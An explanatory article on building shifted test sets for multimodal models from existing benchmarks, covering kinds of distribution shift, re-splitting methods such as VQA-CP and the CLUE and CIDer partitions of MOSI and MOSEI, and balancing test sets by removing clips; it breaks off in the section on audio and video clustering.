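# Building shifted test sets for multimodal models from existing benchmarks

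## What a shifted test set is and why the original test split is not enough

A shifted test set is a set of test examples deliberately chosen or built to differ from a model's training data. The difference may be in the inputs, the labels (the correct answers), or the relationship between the two. Researchers use these sets, which many papers call out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets, to find out whether a model has learned the skill a benchmark is meant to measure or only patterns that happen to hold in one dataset. Multimodal models take in several kinds of input (modalities), such as video, audio and text, and these patterns can occur within any modality or in how the modalities are combined.

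### What a random split carries over

Benchmark makers usually split one pool of labelled examples at random into a training set for the model to learn from, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for computing the final score. This test set is called in-distribution because it comes from the same pool as the training data. Many papers call it the IID test set, for "independent and identically distributed".

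A random split makes the parts of a benchmark alike in every respect, up to sampling noise, including patterns nobody intended. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, found that in a benchmark of opinion videos the word "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones. The word doesn't justify a negative label, since people who loved a film say "movie" too. A link like this, which holds in the training data but gives no reason for the label, is called a spurious correlation. Sun, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, report a visual example from the same benchmark, where blue backgrounds go with positive labels. A random split copies both links into the test set, so a model can score higher by relying on them.

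Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, formalize this for visual question answering, where a model answers a question Q about an image V with an answer A. Let S indicate whether an example is in the training or test set. Under random assignment, S is independent of everything else, so the probability of an answer given the question and the image is about the same in both sets. In a designed split, S depends on the question type and the answer, so this probability differs between training and test.

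Splitting the same data both randomly and by a chosen shift shows most plainly how much a random split hides. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) did this in *ControlledShifts* for trajectory prediction, which means forecasting where road users will move next. With a uniform random split, the error in the predicted end position rose by an average of 0.6% from the validation set to the test set. When they instead held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users and masked those road users out, the same error rose by 21%. Each model was trained only once per split, so a difference of a percent or two could easily be chance, but a 21% rise is much less likely to be. However, the average collision rate fell by about 22% on that shifted set, so whether a test set is "harder" depends on the measure used.

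New data do not help if they are produced in the same way as the old data. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a video language model on 10,000 questions that they generated with the templates of VSI-Bench, a benchmark about objects and rooms in videos, but from different scenes. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing the video. For example, more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2", which a model can guess without the video.

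However, an official test split is not always a random draw, so it is worth checking. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes one such check, a classifier trained only to tell training images from official test images in a set of children's chest X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.697, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, compared with 0.503 after the researchers shuffled the partition labels. For healthy chests alone, the AUC was 0.898. The released metadata do not show where the difference comes from. An accidental shift like this cannot replace a designed one, because a drop in score on such a split has no known cause.

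### Three kinds of shift

P is the distribution of the training data, Q is the distribution of the test data, x is the input, and y is the label.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the correct label for a given input does not:

Q(x) ≠ P(x), Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates distribution shift with a model that learns to recognise cats and dogs in photographs and then has to recognise them in cartoons.

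Label shift means that the label prior changes, that is, the share of examples carrying each label, while examples within one label look as they did before:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), Q(x | y) = P(x | y)

Sampling alone can produce a shifted test set. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) describes a malware test set in which oversampling and undersampling produced a mix of 80% malicious and 20% harmless programs.

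Correlation shift needs one more symbol, z, for a feature such as the presence of the word "movie". The link between that feature and the label changes:

Q(z | y) ≠ P(z | y), Q(y) = P(y), Q(x | y, z) = P(x | y, z)

This is the definition of Yi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer*. Holding the label prior fixed rules out label shift. Holding the last term fixed means that negative clips with the word "movie" look like the negative clips with "movie" in training; there are simply more or fewer of them. Everything that moves is visible in one line:

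Q(x, y) = P(y) · Σ_z P(x | y, z) · Q(z | y)

Only the final factor differs from training. A builder who can change that factor alone knows what a drop in score is about.

The three definitions overlap. If a clip fully determines its label, removing or reshuffling clips never changes Q(y | x), so every correlation shift is formally also a covariate shift. This is probably why the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) discusses spurious correlations under covariate shift. The terms are most useful for recording what the builder changed on purpose. A real test set often changes several things at once, and its documentation should list them.

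A shifted test set must keep the original labelling rule. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls it concept shift when the same inputs receive different labels. A model that follows the old rule then scores badly even if it never relied on accidental patterns in the original data, so the set no longer tests what its builder wanted.

### A worked example with one word

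In a hypothetical pool of opinion clips, half are negative and half are positive, and the word "movie" occurs in 80% of the negative clips and 20% of the positive ones. A model could use only this word to classify the clips, answering "negative" if it occurs and "positive" otherwise.

| Set | Negative, with "movie" | Negative, without | Positive, with "movie" | Positive, without | Accuracy of the one-word model |
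|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (1,000 clips) | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 | 80% |
| Random test (200) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| Balanced test (200) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Reversed test (200) | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The label prior is one half in every row, so label shift does not contribute to the fall from 80% to 20%. If the link were 99/1 instead of 80/20, the same model would score 99% on a random test set and 1% on a reversed one. Yi and colleagues prove more generally that, for some training distributions, the best-fitting model is nearly perfect in-distribution but fails on another distribution that differs only by a correlation shift.

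A second model that ignored the word, used what the speaker expresses instead, and got 75% of the clips right in each of the four columns would score 75% on all three test sets. It would rank below the one-word model on a random test set, so anyone choosing between the two by that test would pick the wrong one. Among clips with the same label, the second model's output would not depend on the spurious feature. Yi and colleagues show that a model's expected error stays constant under this condition.

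Most trained models fall somewhere between these two. Let s be a model's accuracy on clips where the word points to the right label, d its accuracy on clips where the word misleads, and a the share of clips of the helpful sort. Its score is then

accuracy = a · s + (1 − a) · d

With s = 95% and d = 60%, the model scores 88% on the random test (a = 0.8), 77.5% on the balanced one (a = 0.5) and 67% on the reversed one (a = 0.2). The gap, meaning the in-distribution score minus the shifted score, equals the change in a times the difference between s and d. It therefore depends on how much the builder changed the correlation as well as on the model, so gaps from two differently built sets are not directly comparable. Real models also show moderate drops. When Sun and colleagues (2022) re-split the opinion videos so that words related differently to sentiment, the score of MAG-BERT, which adds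 audio and video features to a pretrained language model, fell from 82.82% to 74.59%.

The word "movie" appears only in the text, so changing its link to the label is a unimodal shift. In this kind of shift, the builder alters one modality and leaves the others unchanged, as far as the data allow. A multimodal shift alters several modalities at once or changes how they combine. For example, cheerful voices might always accompany kind words in the training clips, while the test clips pair them with harsh words. Each voice and each sentence could have come from the training set. Only the pairing is new, so checking one modality at a time would miss the shift.

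### The two sentiment benchmarks

Much of the work on shifted multimodal test sets uses CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, two collections of YouTube monologues. For each short clip, a model uses text, audio and video to predict the speaker's sentiment on a scale from −3 (most negative) to 3 (most positive). The text is a transcript. Models commonly take the audio as measurements such as pitch and energy, and the video as measurements of the face, including muscle movements, head position and gaze.

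*MOSI* (Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues, 2016) contains 2,199 segments from 93 video blogs by 89 speakers. In each segment, the speaker voices an opinion. The segments average 4.2 seconds and 12 words. Five online workers rated each one, and the label is the mean of their ratings. The workers agreed fairly well (0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people who tried to predict the label still missed it by 0.61 on average.

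In their experiments, Zadeh and colleagues kept each speaker's clips in a single part of the split, so that a model could not benefit from recognising a person. This is stricter than assigning clips at random, but a model can still benefit from relying on the word "movie", because the speakers in the test part talk about films in much the same way as those in the training part.

*Multimodal Language Analysis in the Wild* (Zadeh, Liang and colleagues, 2018) describes MOSEI, the larger successor, which has 23,453 sentences from 3,228 videos, with 1,000 speakers and 250 topics. Three workers rated each sentence. Reviews are the most common topic, at 16.2% of the videos, and the labels lean slightly towards positive.

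Other papers give different sizes for MOSEI, which can confuse a reader who wants to reproduce a result. *MIAR* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, lists 16,326 training, 1,871 validation and 4,659 test clips, for a total of 22,856, and Sun and colleagues (2023) use the same total. The 5,000 videos that some papers mention are the pool before Zadeh and colleagues checked its quality. MOSI has 1,284 training, 229 validation and 686 test clips, which leaves little room for deleting any from the test set.

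Models usually predict a number, and researchers then convert it into one of two classes. They do this in two ways:

- Negative/non-negative puts scores below 0 in one class and scores of 0 or above in the other, so neutral clips count as non-negative.
- Negative/positive compares scores below 0 with scores above 0, and clips labelled exactly 0 drop out of the test.

The choice of scoring affects which clips count and what the label prior is, and it can change which model scores higher. In Sun and colleagues' (2023) results on the original MOSEI test set, the earlier model Self-MM beats their own model, GEAR, by 84.69% to 84.06% on negative/non-negative, but GEAR leads by 85.88% to 85.35% on negative/positive. Both scorings are also sensitive to small differences in ratings near zero. If four of MOSI's five raters call a clip neutral and the fifth calls it weakly negative, the mean is −0.2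 and the clip counts as negative. An in-distribution score and a shifted score are comparable only if both use the same scoring.

### A different task: detecting unfamiliar inputs

Research on out-of-distribution detection shares much of this vocabulary but gives the model a different task, which is to flag inputs that are unlike its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* gives an example of covariate shift in which a vision model trained on daytime images receives night-time ones. A good detector would flag the night-time images, whereas a model that does well on a shifted test set would still recognise a pedestrian in them.

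Tests of out-of-distribution detection use different data from tests of accuracy under shift. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) covers both covariate shift and semantic shift, where classes appear that were not in the training data. None of the model's possible answers is right for an object of an unknown class, so researchers score how well the detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones instead of scoring accuracy. In a shifted test set for sentiment analysis or question answering, every example still has a valid label, and the score is accuracy or something close to it. Detection results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would have answered correctly. Some work falls between the two tasks. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) lets a model decline to answer questions about music videos, and reports both how many questions the model answers and how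 often those answers are wrong.

### Five ways to build one

Re-splitting divides the whole dataset again so that the training and test sets differ in a chosen way. Navarro and colleagues reduce the method to two functions. One describes each example by some property, and the other assigns examples within part of that property's range to the test set. The examples themselves are unchanged. Models need retraining because a published version may have been trained on clips that are now in the test set.

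The other four routes do not change the training data. In balancing by removal, the builder deletes test examples until a chosen feature no longer predicts the label, as Sun and colleagues (2023) did with the original MOSI and MOSEI test sets. Another route is to reword the test questions. *Look, Listen, and Answer* (2024) does this to build MUSIC-AVQA-R, expanding 9,129 template-made test questions about musical performances to 211,572, and reports accuracy separately for common answers (the head) and rare ones (the tail). *FortisAVQA and MAVEN* (2025) treats head accuracy as a proxy for in-distribution performance and tail accuracy as a proxy for performance under shift. Because MUSIC-AVQA-R keeps the original training and validation sets, the experiments in *Knowing When to Answer* could reuse models already trained on them.

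Corruption adds blur, background noise or typing errors to the input that should not change the correct answer. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics* classifies it as covariate shift. Borrowing tests the model on a related dataset that somebody else collected. The builder then controls very little of what changes, so they also have to measure the difference. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) measures it separately for images, for questions and for the two together, using a distance measure from detection research.

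Retraining matters less for many recent benchmarks because, as Brown and colleagues note, most benchmarks for multimodal language models have only a test set. Re-splitting such a benchmark would require using part of the test set for training. The other four routes can still be carried out, but the builder often cannot inspect the model's training data and then has to argue that the test set is shifted without measuring the shift.

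| Route | What changes | What stays fixed | Must the model be retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-splitting | Which examples fall in training and which in test, and with that a chosen feature or its link to the label | The examples and their labels | Yes |
| Balancing by removal | The link between a feature and the label in the test set; also its size, and often its label prior | The training data and the clips that remain | No |
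| Rewording and grouping by answer rarity | The wording of test questions, and the separate reporting of head and tail | The training data, the videos and the correct answers | No |
| Corruption | The quality of the video, audio or text at test time | The training data and the labels | No |
| Borrowing other datasets | The source of the inputs, and usually the label prior and several correlations with it | The training data and the task | No, provided the labels can be matched |

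## Re-splitting a dataset so that training and test differ

The hard parts of re-splitting are choosing which property should differ between training and test, and then checking which other properties changed with it.

### A description and a rule

In the notation of Navarro and colleagues, a characterisation function c turns each example s into a description, which can be a number, a category or a vector. A splitting function f then looks at where the description falls relative to the whole dataset and assigns the example to one side:

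s → c(s) → f(c(s)) ∈ {seen, unseen}

Training and validation use only the seen part, and the unseen part becomes the shifted test set. Because the functions are separate, a builder can replace one without changing the other, and splits made with different descriptions still come from the same pool.

Their three driving benchmarks, all made from the same roughly 45,000 scenes, show how much the two functions can vary. In two of them, c describes each scene with a single number and f applies a threshold. One of these is the split by irrelevant road users, and the other holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest score for how much the surrounding traffic endangers the car. In the third benchmark, c turns the road map into a graph and the graph into a vector, and f clusters these vectors and holds out the most clearly separated clusters. The training set keeps the varied road layouts, and the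 test set gets narrow, unusual ones, such as a straight high-speed corridor.

The method also applies to opinion clips, where c could be the length of the transcript, the loudness of the voice or the share of frames in which the face is visible. The variable c could also be a pair of properties. Navarro and colleagues mention an earlier driving benchmark, LongComp, that describes each scene by the car's own situation and the traffic around it, and tests on new combinations of the two. The same idea would produce the multimodal shift from the earlier example if c recorded the tone of voice and the polarity of the words, and f held out the clips that pair a cheerful voice with harsh words. The training set must still contain cheerful voices with kind words and flat voices with harsh ones, or the test will measure the effect of unfamiliar voices as well as unfamiliar pairings.

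Re-splitting a dataset keeps the format and quality of the data the same. Navarro and colleagues argue that this makes the induced shift the only difference between training and test data, but a property of real data seldom varies alone. Scenes with many irrelevant road users are probably busier in other ways too, and clips with long transcripts probably contain more hedged opinions. A builder should therefore tabulate every other recorded property for both sets, starting with the label.

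Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Navarro and colleagues retrain each model on a uniform random split with the same proportions, and they measure the in-distribution score on the validation part. If researchers also use that part to choose settings, its score will be slightly too high, so it is safer to divide the seen side into three parts and reserve one solely for in-distribution testing.

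### Whole clusters of questions: VQA-CP

The simplest well-known case in multimodal research is VQA-CP ("changing priors"), which Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues published in 2018. They took an existing benchmark of questions about photographs and grouped the questions by opening words and answer. For example, questions that begin "How many" and have the answer "2" formed one cluster, and those with the answer "3" formed another. They then put each whole cluster in either the training set or the test set.

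In the terms of the recipe, c(s) is the pair (opening words, answer), and f assigns each pair to training or test. Suppose the "How many" clusters for "1" and "2" go to training and those for "3" and "4" go to test. A model that has learned to answer "2" to every "How many" question gets all of these test questions wrong, whereas it might get a third of such questions right on a random split. A model that counts the objects should lose much less accuracy, because the training and test photographs still come from the same collection.

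The answer "3" must still appear somewhere in training, for example after a different opening, or the model would be tested on an answer it had no chance to learn. To avoid this, Agrawal and colleagues assigned clusters greedily, trying at each step to cover the words in the test clusters with training clusters.

Assigning whole clusters also makes the shift very regular. The common training answers for an opening are wrong at test time, so a method can gain points just by avoiding them. Less extreme splits, with 80% of a cluster on one side and 20% on the other, make the shift less regular but also smaller.

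### Splits by recorded metadata

Many datasets record who was filmed, where, and doing what. *ARGaze* (2026), a paper on estimating where a camera wearer is looking, uses such records to split EgoExo4D, a collection of videos of people doing skilled activities. The split holds out tasks, recording sites and participants, as long as enough coverage remains for training.

This kind of description does not depend on any model or on the label, and a reader understands at once what "a site the model has never seen" means. It also matches a practical question for users, which is how well the system works on new people and places, because a deployed model is always used with them.

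The coverage condition matters because held-out categories use up data quickly. Take a hypothetical dataset with five sites, eight tasks and many participants, with recordings spread evenly over all combinations. A builder who holds out one site, two tasks and a fifth of the participants, and removes from training every recording that involves any of them, keeps

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 48%

of the recordings for training. Only 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 1% are new in all three respects at once. The other 51% are new in one or two, and a single score over all of them would mix several different shifts. It is more informative to report the score separately for recordings where only the site is new, only the task is new, and so on.

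Real recordings are also rarely spread evenly across sites and tasks. If most of the cooking was filmed at one site, holding out that site also removes most of the cooking from training, and a drop in score could come from the unfamiliar kitchen or the unfamiliar task. Cross-tabulating sites, tasks and participants before the split shows which of these can be separated.

Metadata also give limited control over spurious correlations. In MOSEI, for example, a builder could train on the film reviews and test on the other topics, but the word "movie" would then be rare in the test set. A model that uses the word to predict a negative opinion would lose that cue, but would seldom make errors because of it. Testing for such errors requires many clips in which "movie" goes with a positive label.

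### Searching for a split of MOSI and MOSEI

Sun and colleagues (2022) wanted to change every word's link to the label at once. Judging each clip separately can't achieve this, because whether a clip belongs in the test set depends on which other clips are already there. They therefore searched over whole partitions with simulated annealing, which tries small random changes, keeps every one that brings the split closer to a target, and sometimes keeps one that moves it further away. The split is now known as CLUE, after the model they published with it.

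The search works on a table of word-by-label distributions. For a word w and a sentiment category k, let φ(w, k) be the share of the clips containing w that belong to category k. If 60 of the 100 clips with "movie" are negative, φ("movie", negative) = 0.6. The algorithm starts from a random division and computes this table for both sides. It then measures how far the division is from the target:

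V = Σ | |φ_seen(w, k) − φ_unseen(w, k)| − |φ_Δ(w, k)| |

The sum runs over all words and categories, and φ_Δ is the builder's target difference between the two sides. V = 0 would mean that every word differs between the sides by exactly this target.

At each step, the algorithm exchanges some examples between the sides, using three kinds of perturbation borrowed from work on the travelling salesman problem, and recomputes V. If V has not risen, the new division replaces the old one. If V has risen, the algorithm may still accept the change, with a probability that depends on a "temperature". Accepting some bad moves early lets the search leave a division that no single exchange can improve. The temperature starts at 0.5, and the algorithm multiplies it by 0.99 after each round of exchanges.

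Sun and colleagues give the number of iterations as 800. In the algorithm as printed, this number limits both the rounds and the exchanges within each round, for a total of 640,000 proposed exchanges. The temperature would end near 0.00016.

After the search, the unseen side becomes the shifted test set. Sun and colleagues randomly divided the seen side into a training set, a validation set and an in-distribution test set the same size as the shifted one.

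| Part | MOSI (videos) | MOSEI (videos) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 59 | 1,830 |
| Validation | 10 | 324 |
| In-distribution test | 12 | 330 |
| Shifted test | 12 | 330 |

The MOSI column adds up to all 93 videos. The MOSEI column adds up to 2,814, although the dataset's authors count 3,228.

#### A toy swap

This example uses two words, "movie" and "really", and tracks only the share of negative clips. On each side, ten clips contain "movie" and ten contain "really". The target difference in that share between the sides is 0.4 for each word. The sides start out identical, so V = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

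The first proposal swaps a negative clip containing "movie" on the unseen side with a positive clip containing "movie" on the seen side. Neither clip contains "really". The second proposal happens to reverse this swap.

| State | "movie", seen | "movie", unseen | "really", seen | "really", unseen | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| After the first swap | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 |
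| If the second swap went through | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.8 |

The algorithm accepts the first swap because V falls. The second would raise V by 0.2. Under the standard rule of simulated annealing, the probability of accepting a worse state is

exp(−(V_new − V_old) / temperature)

The probability is exp(−0.4), or 67%, at the starting temperature of 0.5. It falls to 34% after 100 rounds, when the temperature is 0.183, and to 5% after 200 rounds, so the search often accepts a worse split early on but rarely does later.

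The printed algorithm has the opposite sign. It accepts a worse state if exp((V_new − V_old) / temperature) exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. For a worse state the exponent is positive, so the expression is always greater than 1 (exp(0.4) = 1.49 in the toy example) and the algorithm would accept every worsening swap. Since it also accepts every improving swap, the temperature would have no effect and the result would be another random division.

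The published split was probably not made this way, and the sign in the printed rule is more likely a misprint. With 330 test videos, a random division of MOSEI would give the training and test sets nearly the same word distributions. Sun and colleagues instead show clear differences for the frequent words, and all six existing models they tested lose between 7.7 and 11.4 points of accuracy on the shifted set. Their code is public, so anyone reusing the method should check the sign there and use the standard rule in a new implementation.

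#### What the objective leaves open

The toy swap also changed the label prior, because it moved a negative clip to the seen side and a positive clip to the unseen side. V does not penalise this. For very common words, the change is unavoidable. If a word occurs in nearly every clip, the share of negatives among clips containing it is nearly the same as the share among all clips, so the search cannot change one without changing the other. A drop in score on such a split can therefore come partly from label shift.

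A builder can prevent this by exchanging only clips with the same label. Starting again from the first row of the table, suppose the builder moves a negative clip with "movie" to the seen side and a negative clip without it to the unseen side. The negative share among "movie" clips becomes 7 of 11 on the seen side and 5 of 9 on the unseen side. The difference is 0.08 instead of 0.2, so the search takes more steps, but the label prior does not change.

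V also ignores the direction of the change because it uses absolute values. If 60% of the training clips with some word are negative and the target difference is 0.3, then 30% and 90% in the test set fit the target equally well. At 90%, a model that treats the word as a negative cue does better on the test set than on the training data. The split therefore contains words that mislead such a model and may contain others that help it.

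The sum includes all words, even those that express an opinion. Changing the link between "great" and positive labels changes the proportion of clips where the speaker says "not great" or uses the word sarcastically, and such clips are hard for reasons unrelated to spurious correlations. The sum as printed also gives rare words the same weight as frequent ones. The share for a word that occurs in only four test clips can easily differ from its true value by 0.25 by chance, so part of the target difference is present before the search begins. Restricting the sum to reasonably frequent words without sentiment of their own, such as "movie", would make the cause of a drop in performance much clearer.

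### How models score on the CLUE split

CLUE, the model, tries to remove the direct influence of the text. It adds a small text-only branch to an existing multimodal model and trains the two together. For a shifted test clip it computes the prediction from everything and then subtracts a multiple of the prediction it would make if it had only the text branch:

final prediction = prediction(text, audio, video) − τ · prediction(text only)

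On the in-distribution test set, Sun and colleagues left out the subtraction.

The table gives percent accuracy for negative/non-negative classification, the only two-class scoring reported for both test sets. TFN, LMF and MulT are older models that combine the three modalities in different ways, and MISA separates what the modalities share from what is specific to each.

| Model | MOSEI, in-distribution | MOSEI, shifted | Gap | MOSI, in-distribution | MOSI, shifted | Gap |
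|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFN | 81.59 | 71.23 | 10.36 | 80.24 | 73.02 | 7.22 |
| LMF | 79.59 | 68.16 | 11.43 | 79.85 | 73.54 | 6.31 |
| MulT | 81.05 | 72.56 | 8.49 | 79.61 | 75.00 | 4.61 |
| MAG-BERT | 82.82 | 74.59 | 8.23 | 83.91 | 75.57 | 8.34 |
| MAG-BERT with CLUE | 84.62 | 78.34 | 6.28 | 84.37 | 77.25 | 7.12 |
| MISA | 82.17 | 74.48 | 7.69 | 83.52 | 75.90 | 7.62 |
| MISA with CLUE | 84.51 | 77.17 | 7.34 | 84.07 | 78.25 | 5.82 |
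| Self-MM | 83.71 | 74.68 | 9.03 | 84.14 | 76.70 | 7.44 |
| Self-MM with CLUE | 84.52 | 77.76 | 6.76 | 84.31 | 78.75 | 5.56 |

CLUE improves all three models it is added to, on both shifted sets. On negative/positive classification, the largest gains are on MOSEI, where MAG-BERT rises from 76.41% to 80.51% and Self-MM from 74.50% to 79.48%. Sun and colleagues also write that their model's score falls least between the in-distribution and shifted test sets. That holds on MOSEI, but on MOSI MulT has the smallest drop in the table, and also the lowest in-distribution score.

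Their ablations on MOSEI are better evidence that the split works as intended. When they trained only the text branch, which represents each word by a fixed vector, accuracy was 80.31% in-distribution and 65.49% on the shifted set. This fall of almost 15 points is about twice that of most multimodal models. One would expect a shift in word–label links to most affect a model that has only the words to go on.

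The ablations also help explain where CLUE's gains come from. The existing models predict a sentiment score, whereas CLUE trains directly on the classes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of CLUE's text branch. Without the separate training loss for that branch, MAG-BERT with CLUE scores 85.09% in-distribution and 74.37% on the shifted set. It still beats plain MAG-BERT in-distribution, but no longer does on the shifted set. Training on classes therefore seems to account for the better in-distribution score, and the text branch for the better shifted one.

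### Mixed transcripts and a second partition

Zhong, Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts*, found transcripts in the CLUE split that contain words from neighbouring clips. In the original dataset, one speaker ends a remark about retirement accounts with "make sure it's safe". In the CLUE version, the same transcript continues with "this is financial", which belongs to the next clip. Two other transcripts begin with the last words of the previous clip. Zhong and colleagues say that such mixed sentences are frequent, but three examples are not enough to tell how frequent.

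The fault matters more here than it would in an ordinary benchmark. The search computed its distributions from word counts, and the raters' labels do not refer to the extra words, so a word that spills over from a positive clip into a negative one counts towards the wrong label. The extra words also make the text less reliable, which may favour any method that gives the text less weight. A simple comparison of every transcript in the new split with the original transcript of the same clip would have caught the fault.

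Zhong and colleagues also object that the split comes only in a word-aligned version, with the audio and video measurements already matched to individual words, so models that take the raw sequences cannot use it. They add that the test data mix in-distribution and shifted clips, which leaves fewer shifted clips.

Their clip counts for MOSI leave no room for the separate in-distribution test set of 12 videos that Sun and colleagues describe. They list 1,528 training, 270 validation and 400 test clips for the CLUE split, which add up to 2,198 of the dataset's 2,199 clips. When neutral clips are included, the accuracies Sun and colleagues report for CLUE on shifted MOSI, such as 77.25%, 78.25% and 78.75%, are all multiples of 0.25, as they would be on a set of 400. So the shifted scores probably cover all 400 test clips, and it is unclear which clips the in-distribution scores on MOSI come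 from. MOSEI does not have this problem because its two test sets are listed separately.

Zhong and colleagues re-split both datasets for their own model, CIDer, keeping the sizes of the standard splits. They provide the data in aligned and unaligned form. Both teams made separate partitions for two-class and seven-class sentiment, so the two-class and seven-class scores come from models trained on different sets.

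| Two-class partition | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI, CLUE | 1,528 | 270 | 400 |
| MOSI, CIDer | 1,284 | 229 | 686 |
| MOSEI, CLUE | 16,957 | 1,848 | 2,467 in-distribution, 1,715 shifted |
| MOSEI, CIDer | 16,326 | 1,871 | 4,659 |

The larger test sets are an improvement, but the new partition has no in-distribution test set. To compute a performance gap, researchers have to train the model again on the standard split and compare two trained models on two unrelated tests. Setting aside a few hundred training clips from the new partition would solve this. The label prior can also still differ between training and test, because Zhong and colleagues define the shift as a change in word distribution and the change in label distribution it causes.

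Methods rank quite differently on the new partition. CLUE, with MAG-BERT as its base, reaches 73.7% on MOSI and 73.0% on MOSEI. GEAR, the debiasing model that Sun and colleagues published a year after CLUE, reaches 71.6% and 69.8%. LNLN, a model designed for noisy and missing inputs that does not correct for word–label links, reaches 77.1% and 76.8%. CIDer itself has the best two-class results, 78.1% and 78.7%.

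These figures show that a method's rank among its competitors can depend on which of two similar splits the researchers use. They do not establish that CLUE's correction fails, because Zhong and colleagues retrained the competing models themselves and report no score for plain MAG-BERT, so CLUE's gain over its own base on the new partition is unknown.

Zhong and colleagues added CIDer's correction to two other models, so its effect can be measured against those models without it. It raised DLF from 72.2% to 74.6% on MOSI and from 74.0% to 76.2% on MOSEI, and it raised MPLMM by 3.7 and 5.5 points respectively. At test time, the correction masks most of the transcript, keeping only those of the 100 most frequent words that are unevenly distributed over the labels, and subtracts the prediction for this reduced text. Because the correction targets the same kind of statistic that defines the shift,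 the gains are a fair sign that it works as intended, but they give little reason to expect the same improvement when something other than word frequencies changes.

### Newer models on shifted MOSI

Two more recent papers report results on shifted MOSI, and neither uses the new partition. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents MMCI, which divides the connections between words, sounds and video frames into a "causal" and a "shortcut" part. During training, MMCI combines the causal part of one clip with the shortcut part of another and requires the prediction to stay correct. The paper copies several comparison scores from the CLUE paper, which implies that it uses CLUE's partition. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (Mai and Han, 2026) states that it uses CLUE's partition.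 Its model, CmIR, separates the features of each modality into a stable and an unstable part, and learns to tell them apart by adding noise of different strengths to the features.

Both papers compare their model with ITHP, a multimodal model that isn't designed to remove spurious correlations. The scores below are percent accuracy on negative/positive classification.

| Paper | Model | Standard MOSI | Shifted MOSI (CLUE partition) |
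|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | ITHP | 88.2 | 81.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | MMCI | 89.3 | 83.3 |
| Mai and Han | ITHP | 88.5 | 81.3 |
| Mai and Han | CmIR | 89.6 | 84.4 |

MMCI's gain over ITHP grows from 1.1 points on the standard test set to 2.0 on the shifted one, and CmIR's grows from 1.1 to 3.1. In their text, Mai and Han report an increase from 1.5 to 3.5 points. The 3.5 matches their result on the shifted set with neutral clips included, but the 1.5 does not match their table for the standard set. The difference is larger on seven-class accuracy, where CmIR leads ITHP by 2.1 points on the standard set (49.8% to 47.7%) and by 7.2 on the shifted one (48.5% to 41.3%).

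ITHP is the right comparison for MMCI because both use DeBERTa, a newer language model. CLUE and the models it extends use the older BERT for their main text input. Changing the language model alone can make a substantial difference. On standard MOSI, Jiang and colleagues list MAG at 84.2% with BERT and 86.1% with DeBERTa. On the shifted set, ITHP reaches 81.3% without any correction, while Self-MM reaches 79.9% with CLUE. A lead over CLUE on this set is therefore weak evidence that a newer correction is better.

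It is unclear why CmIR improves results. Its theory assumes training environments in which the unreliable features change while the link between the stable features and the label remains. But Mai and Han add the same kind of noise to positive and negative clips, so "movie" is still linked to a negative label in every artificial environment, though the link is harder to detect. The method may help simply because noise makes a model less likely to rely heavily on any single feature.

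The two sets of results are also not fully independent, because Sijie Mai is an author of both papers and both report the same five scores for ITHP on the shifted set. Neither paper tests on shifted MOSEI, so both claims depend on the small MOSI set and on the transcripts that Zhong and colleagues criticise. With neutral clips included, MMCI scores 81.2% and ITHP 79.5%. If the set has 400 clips, that is a lead of about seven clips, and CmIR's lead over ITHP on the same measure is about fourteen.

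## Removing test clips to break audio, video and combined correlations

Balancing by removal only deletes test clips, so models don't need to be retrained as they do after re-splitting. In the paper that introduced GEAR, Sun and colleagues used this removal method to build four shifted sets from each of the standard MOSI and MOSEI test sets: one for text, one for audio, one for video, and a combined one.

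### Equal labels for every word and every cluster

The text set comes from the same kind of simulated annealing that Sun and colleagues used for the CLUE split, but the search now selects a subset of the test clips in which every word is spread as evenly as possible over the sentiment categories. For example, "movie" should occur in as many positive clips as negative ones.

Audio and video have no words to count. What a model receives is a sequence of measurements, and no single number in it corresponds to something a person would name. Sun and colleagues therefore grouped similar clips with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It treats each clip as a point x_i and looks for k centres μ that make the total squared distance from each clip to the centre of its own cluster, c(i), as small as possible:

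Σ_i ‖x_i − μ_c(i)‖²

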